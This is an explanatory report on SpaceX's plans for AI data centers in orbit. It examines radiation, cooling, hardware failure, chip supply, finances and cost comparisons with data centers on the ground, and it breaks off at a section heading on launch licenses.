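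SpaceX cites Starlink's record as evidence that its hardware can survive in space without repair. Two generations of Starlink satellites have withstood vibration, shock and vacuum with an average uptime of 99.9%, or less than nine hours of downtime a year each. This is good evidence about the spacecraft but weaker evidence about the computers, because those satellites carry communications hardware and launched on Falcon 9.

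Nvidia has redesigned its rack for orbit. On December 1 it announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for SpaceX's AI satellites, as Wall (2026) reported in *The heart of Starmind*. It fits 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 central processors into a third of the usual space, and the first launch is due in 2027, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*. It weighs about half a ton, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit*. The design has no cables, which leaves less for vibration to shake loose, and its materials give off little gas in a vacuum.

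Thermal cycling damages hardware more slowly. Most satellites in low orbit pass through the Earth's shadow about 15 times a day, or about 27,000 times in five years, cooling in the dark and warming in sunlight. Materials expand by different amounts, so each cycle strains the joints between them. SpaceX's dawn-dusk orbit would avoid most of these cycles because the satellites would stay in sunlight for most of the year. The processors would still heat up when busy and cool down when idle. SpaceX's *Starmind* page lists AI1's computing power as 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 kilowatts on average.

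Micrometeoroids are grains of rock, mostly smaller than sand, that strike at ten kilometers per second or more. A hit on a solar array usually destroys a few cells, but a hit on a coolant line can disable the whole spacecraft. In December 2022, a Soyuz capsule docked at the International Space Station lost its coolant through a hole less than a millimeter wide, which Russian officials blamed on a micrometeoroid. AI1 would have up to 110 square meters of radiators with liquid running through them. SpaceX's design includes shielding and redundant pumping loops, according to Tom's Hardware. No practical shield would stop a larger piece of debris, and collisions become more likely as orbits get more crowded.

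### What radiation does to a chip

The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field block most radiation from space before it reaches the ground. A chip in low orbit has much less protection from fast protons and from cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system.

A single particle can leave a trail of electric charge that flips a stored bit, corrupting data without damaging the chip. Over the years, charge also builds up in the chip's insulating layers, until transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure this accumulated dose in rads, a unit of the energy radiation deposits per kilogram of material. Occasionally one particle triggers a surge of current that destroys part of the chip unless a protective circuit cuts the power in time.

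The harm from a flipped bit depends on where it occurs. According to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), radiation can corrupt a model's weights and intermediate results, as well as drivers, the operating system and scheduling decisions. An error in an intermediate result may spoil one answer, while an error in a stored weight can affect every later answer until the system reloads the model.

The traditional remedy is radiation-hardened chips, which use special materials and circuits but are slow. The widely used RAD750 tolerates at least 200,000 rads but runs at only 200 megahertz, according to SpaceWar, which says there is no plausible way to make a hardened H100 this decade. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes that Starlink satellites use some hardened chips, but says such chips can't provide AI computing at a reasonable cost because they are expensive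 and several generations behind.

SpaceX hopes to overcome that limit eventually. According to TechSpot, Johnsen said the first orbital data centers would use Nvidia hardware and later ones would use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab. Since Terafab has yet to produce those chips, the early satellites will depend on how well commercial designs withstand radiation.

Operators can catch errors by running the same calculation on three processors and taking the majority answer, but The Next Web pointed out that this triples the hardware. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends reserving the strongest protection for the functions that need it. Memory can store extra bits that help detect and correct errors, software can save its progress regularly, and simple checks can catch implausible results.

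### Google's radiation tests

The most detailed public evidence on commercial AI chips comes from Google's Project Suncatcher, a research plan for clusters of satellites carrying TPUs, the company's own AI processors. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) published what they called the first radiation results for a processor of this class.

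Researchers put Trillium TPUs and their host server in a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons at the University of California, Davis. While the beam was on, the chips ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They estimated that a TPU in a Sun-synchronous orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 rads over a five-year mission.

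The memory stacked beside the processor showed irregularities first, at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the mission dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team gave a single chip and equal to a century's exposure in that orbit. The team found no permanent failure from accumulated dose. SpaceWar cited the same test as a reason for doubt, writing that a shielded satellite in low orbit would reach 2,000 rads in under two years. At Google's estimated dose rate, it would take about 13 years.

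Accumulated damage therefore looks manageable for a five-year mission. Momentary errors were far more common. The table converts Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' results into the expected time between errors in orbit.

| Fault | Average dose per fault (rads) | Average interval at 150 rads a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | About 17 | 6 weeks |
| Memory error the chip could detect but not correct | About 44 | 3.5 months |
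| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 | 2.7 years |
| Crash caused by the host's central processor | 450 | 3 years |
| Crash caused by the TPU | About 5,000 | 33 years |

The researchers considered the rate of undetected errors "likely acceptable" for inference. If a chip answered one request a second, radiation would silently corrupt about one answer in three million.

Errors do more harm in training, because processors build on one another's results and a single error can spread. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same error rates would produce an undetected wrong result about every 36 seconds and an uncorrectable memory error about every minute and a half. In Google's tests, every such memory error stopped the program. A training run that had to restart that often would make little progress, so a cluster of this size would need better protection or software that could carry on without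 the affected chip. Google's team wrote that the effect on training needs further study.

The test has other limits. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which deposit more energy than protons and are a major cause of sudden burnout. At its highest setting, the beam delivered a five-year dose in 45 seconds, too fast to show much about how radiation combines with years of heat and wear. Nvidia's chips may also respond differently from Google's.

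Radiation exposure also depends on altitude. Google's satellites would fly at about 650 kilometers, while SpaceX's could fly between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, according to Hu (2026), in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了*. Radiation rises steeply toward the top of that range, where satellites enter the inner of Earth's two belts of trapped particles. SpaceX could add shielding, but even 10 millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter.

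Solar storms can push the radiation dose well above the average for hours or days. Satellites in near-polar orbits are more exposed because Earth's magnetic field gives less protection near the poles. Storms also heat the upper atmosphere, which swells and drags on low satellites. SpaceX lost nearly 40 newly launched Starlink satellites this way in February 2022. SpaceX acknowledged in the risk factor that space weather had already disrupted propulsion, power and communications equipment, and that its shielding and hardened parts "may not be sufficient".

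### Getting rid of the heat

Journalists covering the plan have paid much attention to cooling, and so has Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March that "we have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). SpaceX's risk factors about operations, however, do not mention the difficulty of removing heat in orbit. Thermal cycles are changes in temperature, which is a different problem from a processor's steady output of heat. SpaceX did warn about cooling for data centers on the ground, which may run short of water.

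By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a flat panel that radiates from both faces sheds P = 2εσAT⁴, where A is the area of one face. For 100 kilowatts, with an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 330 kelvin (57 °C), that gives:

A = 100,000 ÷ (2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴) ≈ 83 square meters

This leaves out heat the panel would absorb from the Sun and the Earth. If one face pointed straight at the Sun and absorbed 20% of the light, the panel would need to be about 107 square meters, so designers keep radiators edge-on to the Sun. The Earth's infrared radiation is harder to avoid. It would add roughly 50 watts per square meter to each face of a panel perpendicular to the Earth's surface, raising the required area to about 90 square meters.

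A radiator at 300 kelvin would need 121 square meters to shed the same 100 kilowatts, and one at 360 kelvin (87 °C) would need only 58. But the chips have to run hotter than the radiator, and processors typically slow down or shut off at around 90 to 100 °C.

The 110 square meters given for AI1's planned radiators is probably the area of one face, which would be consistent with this calculation. The radiators could then shed the average load of 120 kilowatts at about 48 °C and the 150-kilowatt peak at about 67 °C, again ignoring outside heat. If the figure counts both faces, they would have to run at about 109 °C even at the average load, too hot to cool ordinary processors.

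The design still places heavy demands on the radiators. Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared AI1 with the International Space Station, whose main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million. On average, AI1 would have to shed about six and a half times as much heat per square meter. The station's coolant runs just a few degrees above freezing, and running at 48 °C instead would explain slightly less than a factor of two. SpaceX would have to make up the rest with a more efficient design or smaller safety margins.

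Musk dismissed the concern in March, citing the Starlink satellites as evidence that SpaceX already "knows how to do heat rejection". Those satellites show that SpaceX can cool electronics in orbit, but on a smaller scale. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that the solar panels of a recent Starlink model produce about 28 kilowatts, less than a quarter of the average heat from AI1's computers alone.

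SpaceX now advertises cooling as an advantage because its satellites would need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. It expects to cut the power that cooling uses by a factor of ten. That is plausible, since a radiator needs electricity only for its pumps, but the operator has to launch the radiator. SpaceX says AI1 provides 70 kilowatts per ton, compared with 100 in its IPO filing. At that ratio, a million tons of satellites would supply 70 gigawatts of compute instead of 100.

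So physics allows a satellite to cool this much computing hardware with a radiator of reasonable size. But SpaceX has not yet shown in orbit that it can build large, lightweight radiators full of pumped liquid that run for years without maintenance.

### AI processors that have already flown

In the same risk factor, SpaceX wrote that neither it nor anyone else had "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute", and that nobody had tested how space affects such infrastructure.

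Starcloud had done something very similar to this months before the public filing, with the H100 satellite that SpaceX had launched on a Falcon 9. In December 2025, Starcloud used the satellite to run Google's language model Gemma and to train a small model with a program called nanoGPT. *Space-CIM* (2026), a paper on cooling AI hardware in space, describes this as the first use of an H100 in orbit.

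Smaller Nvidia processors had flown too. Flaherty's *AI-enabled Nvidia GPU hardware in orbit* described a 402-gram computer with a 256-core GPU on a Loft Orbital satellite. The space-computer maker Aethero flew one of Nvidia's compact Jetson computers in low orbit, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*. By March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) had named six companies using its platforms for space missions.

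SpaceX knew about Starcloud. It cited an article by the startup's chief executive in its filing, and on May 26 Starcloud announced that it would buy SpaceX lasers for its next 25 satellites. SpaceX still kept the sentence in its June 1 amendment. The claim is accurate if "orbital AI compute" means many satellites working together as a data center, which is how SpaceX generally uses the term. But "attempted to operate" is broad, and an investor could easily conclude that no data-center processor had ever run in space. That error makes the plan look riskier than it is, which is safer in a warning than understating the risk.

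Starcloud's flight showed that a commercial AI chip can survive launch and then run and train models in orbit. It showed little about a data center, because it did not test heat removal on the scale SpaceX needs or whether many satellites can share one job. The chip, an H100, draws up to 700 watts, while AI1's computers would draw about 170 times as much.

Testing a single chip also provides very little evidence of reliability. A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing fails in a trial, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below three divided by the amount of testing. Even if Starcloud's chip ran for a full year without failing, that one chip-year of testing would only show that the rate is below three failures per chip per year, which is too loose a limit for planning a data center. To show that fewer than 5% of chips fail each year, an operator would need at least 60 chip-years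 without a failure.

An AI1 with 72 GPUs could supply that evidence in less than a year, although chips that share one power supply and cooling system can all fail together. Hu reported that, according to Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX would first test computing hardware on Starlink satellites and then launch the first AI1 units at the end of 2027. Quartz (2026) gave the same target for SpaceX's first demonstrations, citing people who attended the company's investor presentations. That target is slightly earlier than the filing's "as early as 2028".

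### Failed parts and short-lived satellites

On Earth, a technician can replace a failed TPU, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues described as fairly simple and cheap. A failed part in orbit stays broken, and SpaceX warned that such a failure could mean "permanent capacity loss" or force it to retire or replace the satellite.

The company's first answer is to test the hardware extensively on the ground. Electronic parts with manufacturing defects often fail early, so running all the parts hard for days or weeks before launch exposes many of the defective ones. This does not help with parts that wear out later, or with damage from radiation and impacts.

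SpaceX plans to use its Starlink fleet software to move work from a failed satellite to others. This should suit inference well, because each request is separate and another satellite can take the next one. In a large training run, processors work in step, so losing one satellite could halt the rest until they restarted from the last saved copy. Rerouting also works best when failures are scattered, but a solar storm could affect much of the fleet at once, including the satellites meant to take over.

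Moving work elsewhere requires spare capacity, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called providing that capacity the simplest solution. How much an operator needs depends on the failure rate. If 2% of the working processors fail each year, about 90% are left after five years, compared with about 59% if 10% fail each year. SpaceX has not published the rate it expects, so outsiders cannot tell how many extra processors it would have to launch.

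Hardware in orbit is also hard to upgrade. New chip designs appear every two or three years, and operators on Earth swap racks to use them. The Next Web noted that each swap in orbit would require a launch, a docking or a robotic servicing mission. SpaceX intends to replace whole satellites instead, and says mass production will allow "rapid upgrade cycles".

SpaceX would have to replace its satellites regularly in any case, because they run out of propellant, radiation gradually weakens their solar cells, and their moving parts wear out. The company wrote that the satellites' useful life is "inherently shorter" than that of the computers they carry. Chips that still work could therefore burn up in the atmosphere with their satellite, which would make the computing more expensive. Tangermann described a different problem in April, that AI chips may wear out much faster in space.

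Short satellite lifetimes also limit how large the system can grow. SpaceX has not given a lifetime for AI1, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed five years for Starlink satellites. If AI1 lasted as long and SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts a year, capacity in orbit would level off at 500 gigawatts. From the sixth year on, SpaceX would need all 10,000 of its yearly Starship launches to replace the satellites it was losing.

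## Chips, capital and the cost of computing in orbit

SpaceX also needs AI processors for its satellites. In the risk factor on its computing supplies, SpaceX wrote that orbital AI at scale would need "significantly more" chips than it can get now. The company has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers and buys all its GPUs through individual purchase orders. Those suppliers rely on a small group of advanced chip factories and also sell to SpaceX's competitors. SpaceX warned that the suppliers could serve other customers first, raise prices at short notice or demand large prepayments.

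SpaceX would need about 60 million GPUs a year to carry out its full plan of launching 100 gigawatts annually, based on an AI1 satellite with 72 GPUs that uses 120 kilowatts on average. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a July paper by Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, compares that goal with an industry forecast that the whole world will add well under 100 gigawatts for either training or inference in 2030.

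### Terafab and the Nvidia plan

SpaceX hopes to close the gap by building Terafab, a chip factory it is planning in Texas with Tesla and Intel. The company warned that it "may not have other sources of sufficient AI chips" for orbital compute if Terafab failed, and that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project. Even with Terafab, SpaceX expected to keep buying much of its computing hardware from other companies.

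Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, according to *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026). A wafer is a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. Memory chips would take 700,000 wafers and processors the other 300,000. If each processor wafer yields 50 large working chips and each GPU uses two of them, Terafab could make 90 million GPUs a year, or about 150 gigawatts' worth at AI1's ratio of power to GPUs. That would be enough for SpaceX's whole orbital plan, with chips left for Tesla's cars and robots, but far short of Terafab's long-term goal of a terawatt a year.

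Terafab needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. *馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年* (范, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Terafab told ASML it might want up to 100 of them between 2027 and 2030. ASML sold 48 in 2025. It has left most of Terafab's possible orders out of its production forecasts because people inside the company consider the plan too ambitious. At up to $400 million each, 100 machines could cost $40 billion, more than twice the $16.8 billion initial investment reported in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*.

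The schedule looks even harder to meet than the budget. Terafab plans to start pilot production in mid-2027 and volume production in the third quarter of 2028. An advanced chip factory usually takes three to five years to build, according to *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026). Terafab is also licensing Intel's 14A manufacturing process, and Intel does not expect to begin its own trial production with 14A until the second half of 2027. Terafab, a newcomer, would therefore start pilot production at about the same time as Intel or slightly earlier.

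Musk told investors in October that he was not sure Terafab could keep to these dates. He had also said that equipment makers would speed up their deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. Since then the first EUV machine has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027 because Terafab's building for it is not ready.

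The risk that a partner will leave has fallen since the filing. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, confirmed in October that Intel was staying, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026). Intel now earns money from the 14A license, and its staff are helping Terafab choose equipment. SpaceX and Tesla are negotiating a merger that would bring them under one owner, and they aim to put a proposal to shareholders by the end of the year, 范 reported. Tesla has also talked to Intel about making Tesla's chips in Intel's own factories if Terafab is late. That would help Tesla but would not give SpaceX the extra supply it wants from Terafab.

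SpaceX has chosen Nvidia, which already makes chips in volume, to supply its first AI satellites. Musk said in August that the company would build exclusively on Nvidia hardware, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The announcement covered both the satellites and future data centers on the ground. Morningstar's *SpaceX Earnings* leaves open whether this was a retreat from earlier plans. It could be consistent with Johnsen's statement that later satellites would carry Terafab chips. In the meantime, SpaceX will buy from the same supplier as its competitors, without the savings it told investors to expect from its own chips.

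### What the AI business earns and spends

When SpaceX filed, its AI segment was spending far more than it earned. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It also spent $12.7 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers, which was 61% of SpaceX's capital spending and almost twice the $6.8 billion in cash that the whole company's operations brought in. By March 31, 2026, SpaceX owed $29.1 billion. It warned that debt payments would leave less cash for growth, and that lenders could demand early repayment if it broke the terms of its loans.

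Results since the IPO have changed this picture considerably:

| Billions of dollars | 2025, full year | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI segment revenue | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| AI segment capital spending | 12.7 | 7.7 | About 15.8 | 16.4 |
| SpaceX's total capital spending | 20.7 | 10.1 | About 18 | 19.6 |

Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) gives the third-quarter revenue and total spending, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives the AI segment's spending that quarter. The second-quarter AI spending figure is an estimate in Dolphin Research's *SpaceX's Big AI Bet*.

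The AI segment, which SpaceX now calls "Super Intelligence", has probably become profitable. Its operating loss shrank to $1.3 billion in the second quarter, according to ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe*. In the third quarter, SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from Starlink and related services, so the launch and AI segments together earned $0.42 billion. Launch lost $542 million in the second quarter, so unless it did much better in the third, the AI segment must have made a profit.

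Much of the new revenue comes from renting out data centers on the ground to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Google. This gives SpaceX more money to put into satellites and shows that customers will pay for computing on a large scale. It also strengthens the case for spending that money on the ground instead, where the business already has customers. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argued that the building program needs customers outside the technology sector. SpaceX did not disclose in its quarterly filing how much revenue came from such customers.

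In the first nine months of 2026, capital spending on AI was about $40 billion, three times the figure for all of 2025. These totals don't show how much went to orbital compute. SpaceX warned in the filing that its estimates of capital spending "may prove to be inaccurate" because many of the products it was counting on were new and untested. Spending in the second quarter was billions of dollars more than analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026).

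After its IPO, SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, enough for five quarters of capital spending at the third-quarter rate even if its operations brought in nothing. Analysts expect annual capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, Gerut reported. Gerut also reported a forecast that SpaceX's debt would grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. Those figures are probably for total liabilities, which include unpaid bills and other obligations as well as loans, because SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025 were $50.7 billion.

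Large-scale computing in orbit would cost more than any of these forecasts allow for. Van Berkel put the computing hardware in a one-gigawatt data center at $12 billion to $20 billion. At those prices, the chips for even ten gigawatts a year would cost $120 billion to $200 billion. That could use up the entire capital budget analysts expect for 2028, leaving nothing to build or launch the satellites. Chips for the full 100 gigawatts would cost $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion a year.

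SpaceX told investors that its markets were large enough to justify spending on this scale. It estimated its total market at $28.5 trillion, close to the yearly output of the US economy, with AI infrastructure making up less than a tenth. It warned that the estimate might be wrong. For the AI part, SpaceX combined outside projections, including one from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with its own assumptions. These covered the share of computing that would go to AI, how much power it would use, how busy the machines would be and what customers would pay.

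SpaceX's market estimate multiplies demand, use and price, so errors in them compound. If each turned out 20% lower than SpaceX assumed, the market would be about half the size (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The estimate also covers what all customers might spend with all suppliers. The share that orbital data centers could win depends mainly on whether they can match the cost of data centers on the ground.

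### What five years of electricity would pay for

The comparison is easiest to make for one kilowatt of computing. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gave a condition that an orbital system has to meet to compete with data centers on Earth:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_ground

L is the cost of launching one kilogram, B is the cost of building one kilogram of spacecraft, and m is the number of kilograms needed for each kilowatt of computing. C_link and C_ops are the costs per kilowatt of communicating with the ground and of running the system. C_ground is the cost per kilowatt of the infrastructure a data center needs on Earth. The price of the chips does not appear because both kinds of data center must buy them.

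SpaceX's argument begins with electricity. Suppose a data center on the ground pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses another 20% on top of what its computers draw, mostly for cooling. Both figures are assumptions. Over five years, one kilowatt of computing then costs:

5 × 8,760 hours × $0.06 × 1.2 ≈ $3,150

This is close to van Berkel's estimate that energy for a one-gigawatt data center costs $0.6 billion a year, which comes to $3,000 per kilowatt over five years.

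SpaceX's design target is 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Five years of electricity savings would therefore cover launch at up to $315 a kilogram, if the satellite itself were free. SpaceX aims to launch for $185 or less, which would leave at least $130 a kilogram to build a spacecraft with solar arrays, radiators and lasers. A $40,000 car weighing two tons costs $20 a kilogram, and a new airliner costs more than $1,000. Interest makes the target harder to reach, because SpaceX would pay for the launch upfront but save on electricity year by year. At 8% interest, the five years of savings are worth only about $2,520 per kilowatt on launch day, or $252 a kilogram.

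An orbital data center also saves the cost of a building, transformers, backup power and chillers. Turyshev used $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for infrastructure on the ground. But a building lasts much longer than a satellite. If it lasts 20 years, its cost works out to $2,500 to $10,000 per kilowatt for every five years of use.

The table shows the most that SpaceX could pay per kilogram to build and launch a satellite and still match the cost of computing on the ground. It leaves out interest, operations and communications.

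| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Saving electricity only | Also saving a $10,000 facility | Also saving a $40,000 facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (SpaceX's target in the filing) | $315 | $565 | $1,315 |
| 14.3 kg (SpaceX's figure for AI1) | $221 | $396 | $921 |
| 40 kg (Turyshev's example) | $79 | $141 | $329 |

Mass matters as much as the launch price. A satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt would be too expensive even at SpaceX's target launch price of $185 a kilogram, unless it replaced one of the costlier facilities on the ground.

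### The cost of a shorter life for chips

The comparison so far has treated the cost of chips as equal in orbit and on the ground, which is right only if they last equally long in both places. SpaceX expects the satellites to wear out first, and chips are the most expensive part of the system.

Suppose chips cost $35,000 per kilowatt and last six years on the ground but only five in orbit. Their cost per year rises from $5,833 to $7,000, an increase of about $1,170. That is almost twice the roughly $630 a year that moving to orbit saves in electricity. Electricity on the ground would have to cost about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour for the savings to offset the chips' shorter life.

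A complete example adds the building and the launch:

| Cost per kilowatt per year | Ground | Orbit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $5,833 | $7,000 | Assumed price of $35,000 and lives of six and five years |
| Electricity | $631 | $0 | Assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and 20% overhead |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $500 | $0 | Low end of Turyshev's range; assumed life of 20 years |
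| Launch | $0 | $400 | Van Berkel's $200 a kilogram; SpaceX's 10 kilograms per kilowatt |
| Total without the satellite | $6,964 | $7,400 | |

On these assumptions, orbit costs $436 more per year, even before the cost of building the satellite. Different assumptions can reverse this result. If the ground facility cost $40,000 per kilowatt, orbit would cost $1,064 less per year, and SpaceX could afford to spend up to $532 per kilogram on building the satellite. If instead the chips were used for five years in both places, it could afford up to $366 per kilogram. That could well happen, because an operator on the ground may replace chips early when better ones appear.

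The price of chips is the least certain of these numbers. The $35,000 is an assumption, well above van Berkel's range of $12,000 to $20,000. At $20,000, orbit would be $64 a year cheaper than the ground, which would leave only $32 a kilogram for building the satellite. But his range may be too low. He put computing hardware at 35% to 40% of construction costs and cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI whose title puts servers at 60% of the total cost of ownership. If servers also made up 60% of his construction costs, they would cost $21,000 to $36,000 per kilowatt.

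More expensive chips also make orbit less attractive because they account for a larger share of the total cost, so savings on power or buildings have less effect on the customer's final price. For the same reason, SpaceX would gain more from making cheaper chips at Terafab than from free sunlight. But those chips would work on the ground too, so they wouldn't by themselves justify putting a data center in orbit.

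### Two estimates of the cost

Turyshev, who works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated a much higher mass per kilowatt than SpaceX did. He sized a system that delivers one megawatt to its computers and found that the solar arrays, batteries and radiators alone would weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. The rest of the spacecraft brought the total to between 34 and 59 kilograms per kilowatt. One reason his estimate is higher is that he allowed 5.6 square meters of solar array per kilowatt, about twice what the computers alone would need with cells of 25% efficiency. The extra area powers the spacecraft's other systems, recharges the batteries after time in shadow and compensates for the cells weakening over time.

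Turyshev calculated that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an operator could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching satellites combined. Launch alone on a dedicated Falcon 9 costs about $3,400 per kilogram, or 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. If Starship met SpaceX's target of $185 per kilogram, $65 to $815 per kilogram would remain for building the satellites. Turyshev's limits compare the full price of infrastructure on the ground with that of one generation of satellites, without adjusting for how long each lasts. Including the cost of replacing satellites would lower the limits.

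Most of the disagreement with SpaceX is about mass. If a satellite weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Turyshev's method would allow $1,000 to $4,000 per kilogram, and the plan would look far more practical. SpaceX has a strong reason to save weight and has built thousands of satellites, so it may do better than a general model predicts. But AI1 is already heavier than the filing's target and has not flown yet.

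Turyshev also considered two early uses for computers in orbit credible: processing data that satellites collect in space, and adding computing to an existing communications network. General computing for people on Earth would be competitive only if each task needed little data from the ground, the processors stayed busy, the satellites lasted long, and building and launching them became very cheap. SpaceX is aiming at this last market, but it would have an advantage over most newcomers because Starlink already provides much of the communications network.

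Van Berkel was more optimistic about launch costs. He accepted SpaceX's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and expected Starship to launch for $200 a kilogram, so putting one gigawatt in orbit would cost $2 billion. He called this modest beside the $35 billion to $60 billion it costs to build a one-gigawatt data center on the ground. He did not estimate the cost of building the satellites, so his result shows that launch could become affordable but not that the whole system would.

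Van Berkel's main objection is to training large models in orbit. During training, each group of processors works on different data and then shares its results with all the others to keep every copy of the model identical. He compared 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each with about as much computing power as a rack. He measured each network by its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data per second that can pass between one half of the machines and the other.

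| Network of 8,000 machines | Bisection bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Delay across the network (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Racks in a data center | 28,800 | 4 |
| Satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 | 1,800 |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 | 600 |

In a building, cables can give every rack many paths to the others. A satellite can point lasers at only a few neighbors, so data has to pass from one satellite to the next. Van Berkel assumed that each laser link runs at 100 gigabits per second, the speed for Starlink's V2 satellites.

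The effect on training follows from a simple limit:

maximum training speed = bisection bandwidth × calculations per byte exchanged

Van Berkel estimated that a model with a trillion parameters requires about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses between the two halves. That ratio would limit satellites arranged in a cube to 5 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, while the ground system would reach about 2 × 10²¹, 400 times as fast. Van Berkel described his model as crude and roughly estimated that training costs would increase a hundredfold or more.

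Google's researchers have proposed laser links of ten terabits per second, a hundred times as fast, which would bring the cube up to a quarter of the ground system's speed. Groups of processors could also share their results less often, a method researchers have used to train smaller models. Van Berkel saw no obvious replacement for the sharing step itself, and thought it would probably be more than ten years before the largest models could be trained cheaply in orbit.

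He was much more positive about inference. A large model can already run on a handful of racks, and he expected more efficient chips to let it fit on one satellite. Each satellite could then answer its own stream of questions without exchanging much data with the others. SpaceX plans to start with inference, which would avoid most of the network problem.

### Paying more to start sooner

The best economic argument for orbit is speed, because satellites don't have to wait for a grid connection. Turyshev wrote that the limit on new data centers is often the time it takes to deliver power to a particular place, rather than the total energy available. A region can have enough power plants and still lack the transmission lines or transformers to serve a new customer.

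Waiting for a grid connection is expensive because chips lose value even when idle. A chip that costs $35,000 per kilowatt and lasts six years loses $5,833 per kilowatt if it sits idle for a year, as much as nine years of electricity costs. An owner who would otherwise wait a year could therefore pay considerably more for a place in orbit and still save money. An owner who has not yet bought the chips loses a year of profits instead.

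Satellites also involve delays. If chips sit for three months while their satellite is built and waits for launch, the owner loses part of their five-year life worth $1,750 per kilowatt, almost as much as the $2,000 launch. Builders on the ground have other ways to get power quickly, such as running their own gas turbines, as SpaceX did in Memphis. SpaceX warned that this depends on affordable gas, enough turbines and regulations that allow their use. If those conditions become harder to meet, the case for orbit gets stronger.

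For now, SpaceX can add capacity much faster on the ground. Its data centers grew from 1 to 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dolphin Research. Putting the extra 0.4 gigawatts in orbit would have taken 4,000 tons of satellites at SpaceX's design target for power per ton, almost twice the mass it launched in 2025.

Orbital computing capacity would have to grow much faster than that to relieve the power shortage. Turyshev calculated from official projections that American data centers' average power demand would grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year between 2023 and 2028. Supplying that growth from orbit would take 340 to 920 Starship flights a year at 10 kilograms per kilowatt, or four times as many at 40.

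The speed argument also depends on operators having chips but lacking the power to run them. SpaceX warned investors about shortages of both. If chips turn out to be scarcer than power, operators will have to wait for them whether they build in orbit or on the ground.

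## Permits, debris and the crowding of orbit

Data centers in orbit don't have to wait for a grid connection, but they need permits that a building on the ground does not. SpaceX warned investors that it might not get these approvals in time, on acceptable terms "or at all". The FCC had not yet authorized the AI satellites when SpaceX's shares began trading in June. It authorized them in November, with conditions.

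| Approval | Who decides | Main test | Effect of a refusal or long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and reentry licenses | FAA | Danger to the public; environmental effects | Starship cannot fly, or can fly only a limited number of times |
| Satellite and radio authorization | FCC | Public interest; interference with other radio users | SpaceX cannot operate the satellites |
| Debris plan | FCC, with the authorization | Risk of collision and explosion; disposal of old satellites | SpaceX may lose the use of some orbits |
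| International coordination | The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and national regulators | Conflicts with radio systems that other countries registered first | Satellites may have to avoid some frequencies or countries |

### Launch and reentry licenses

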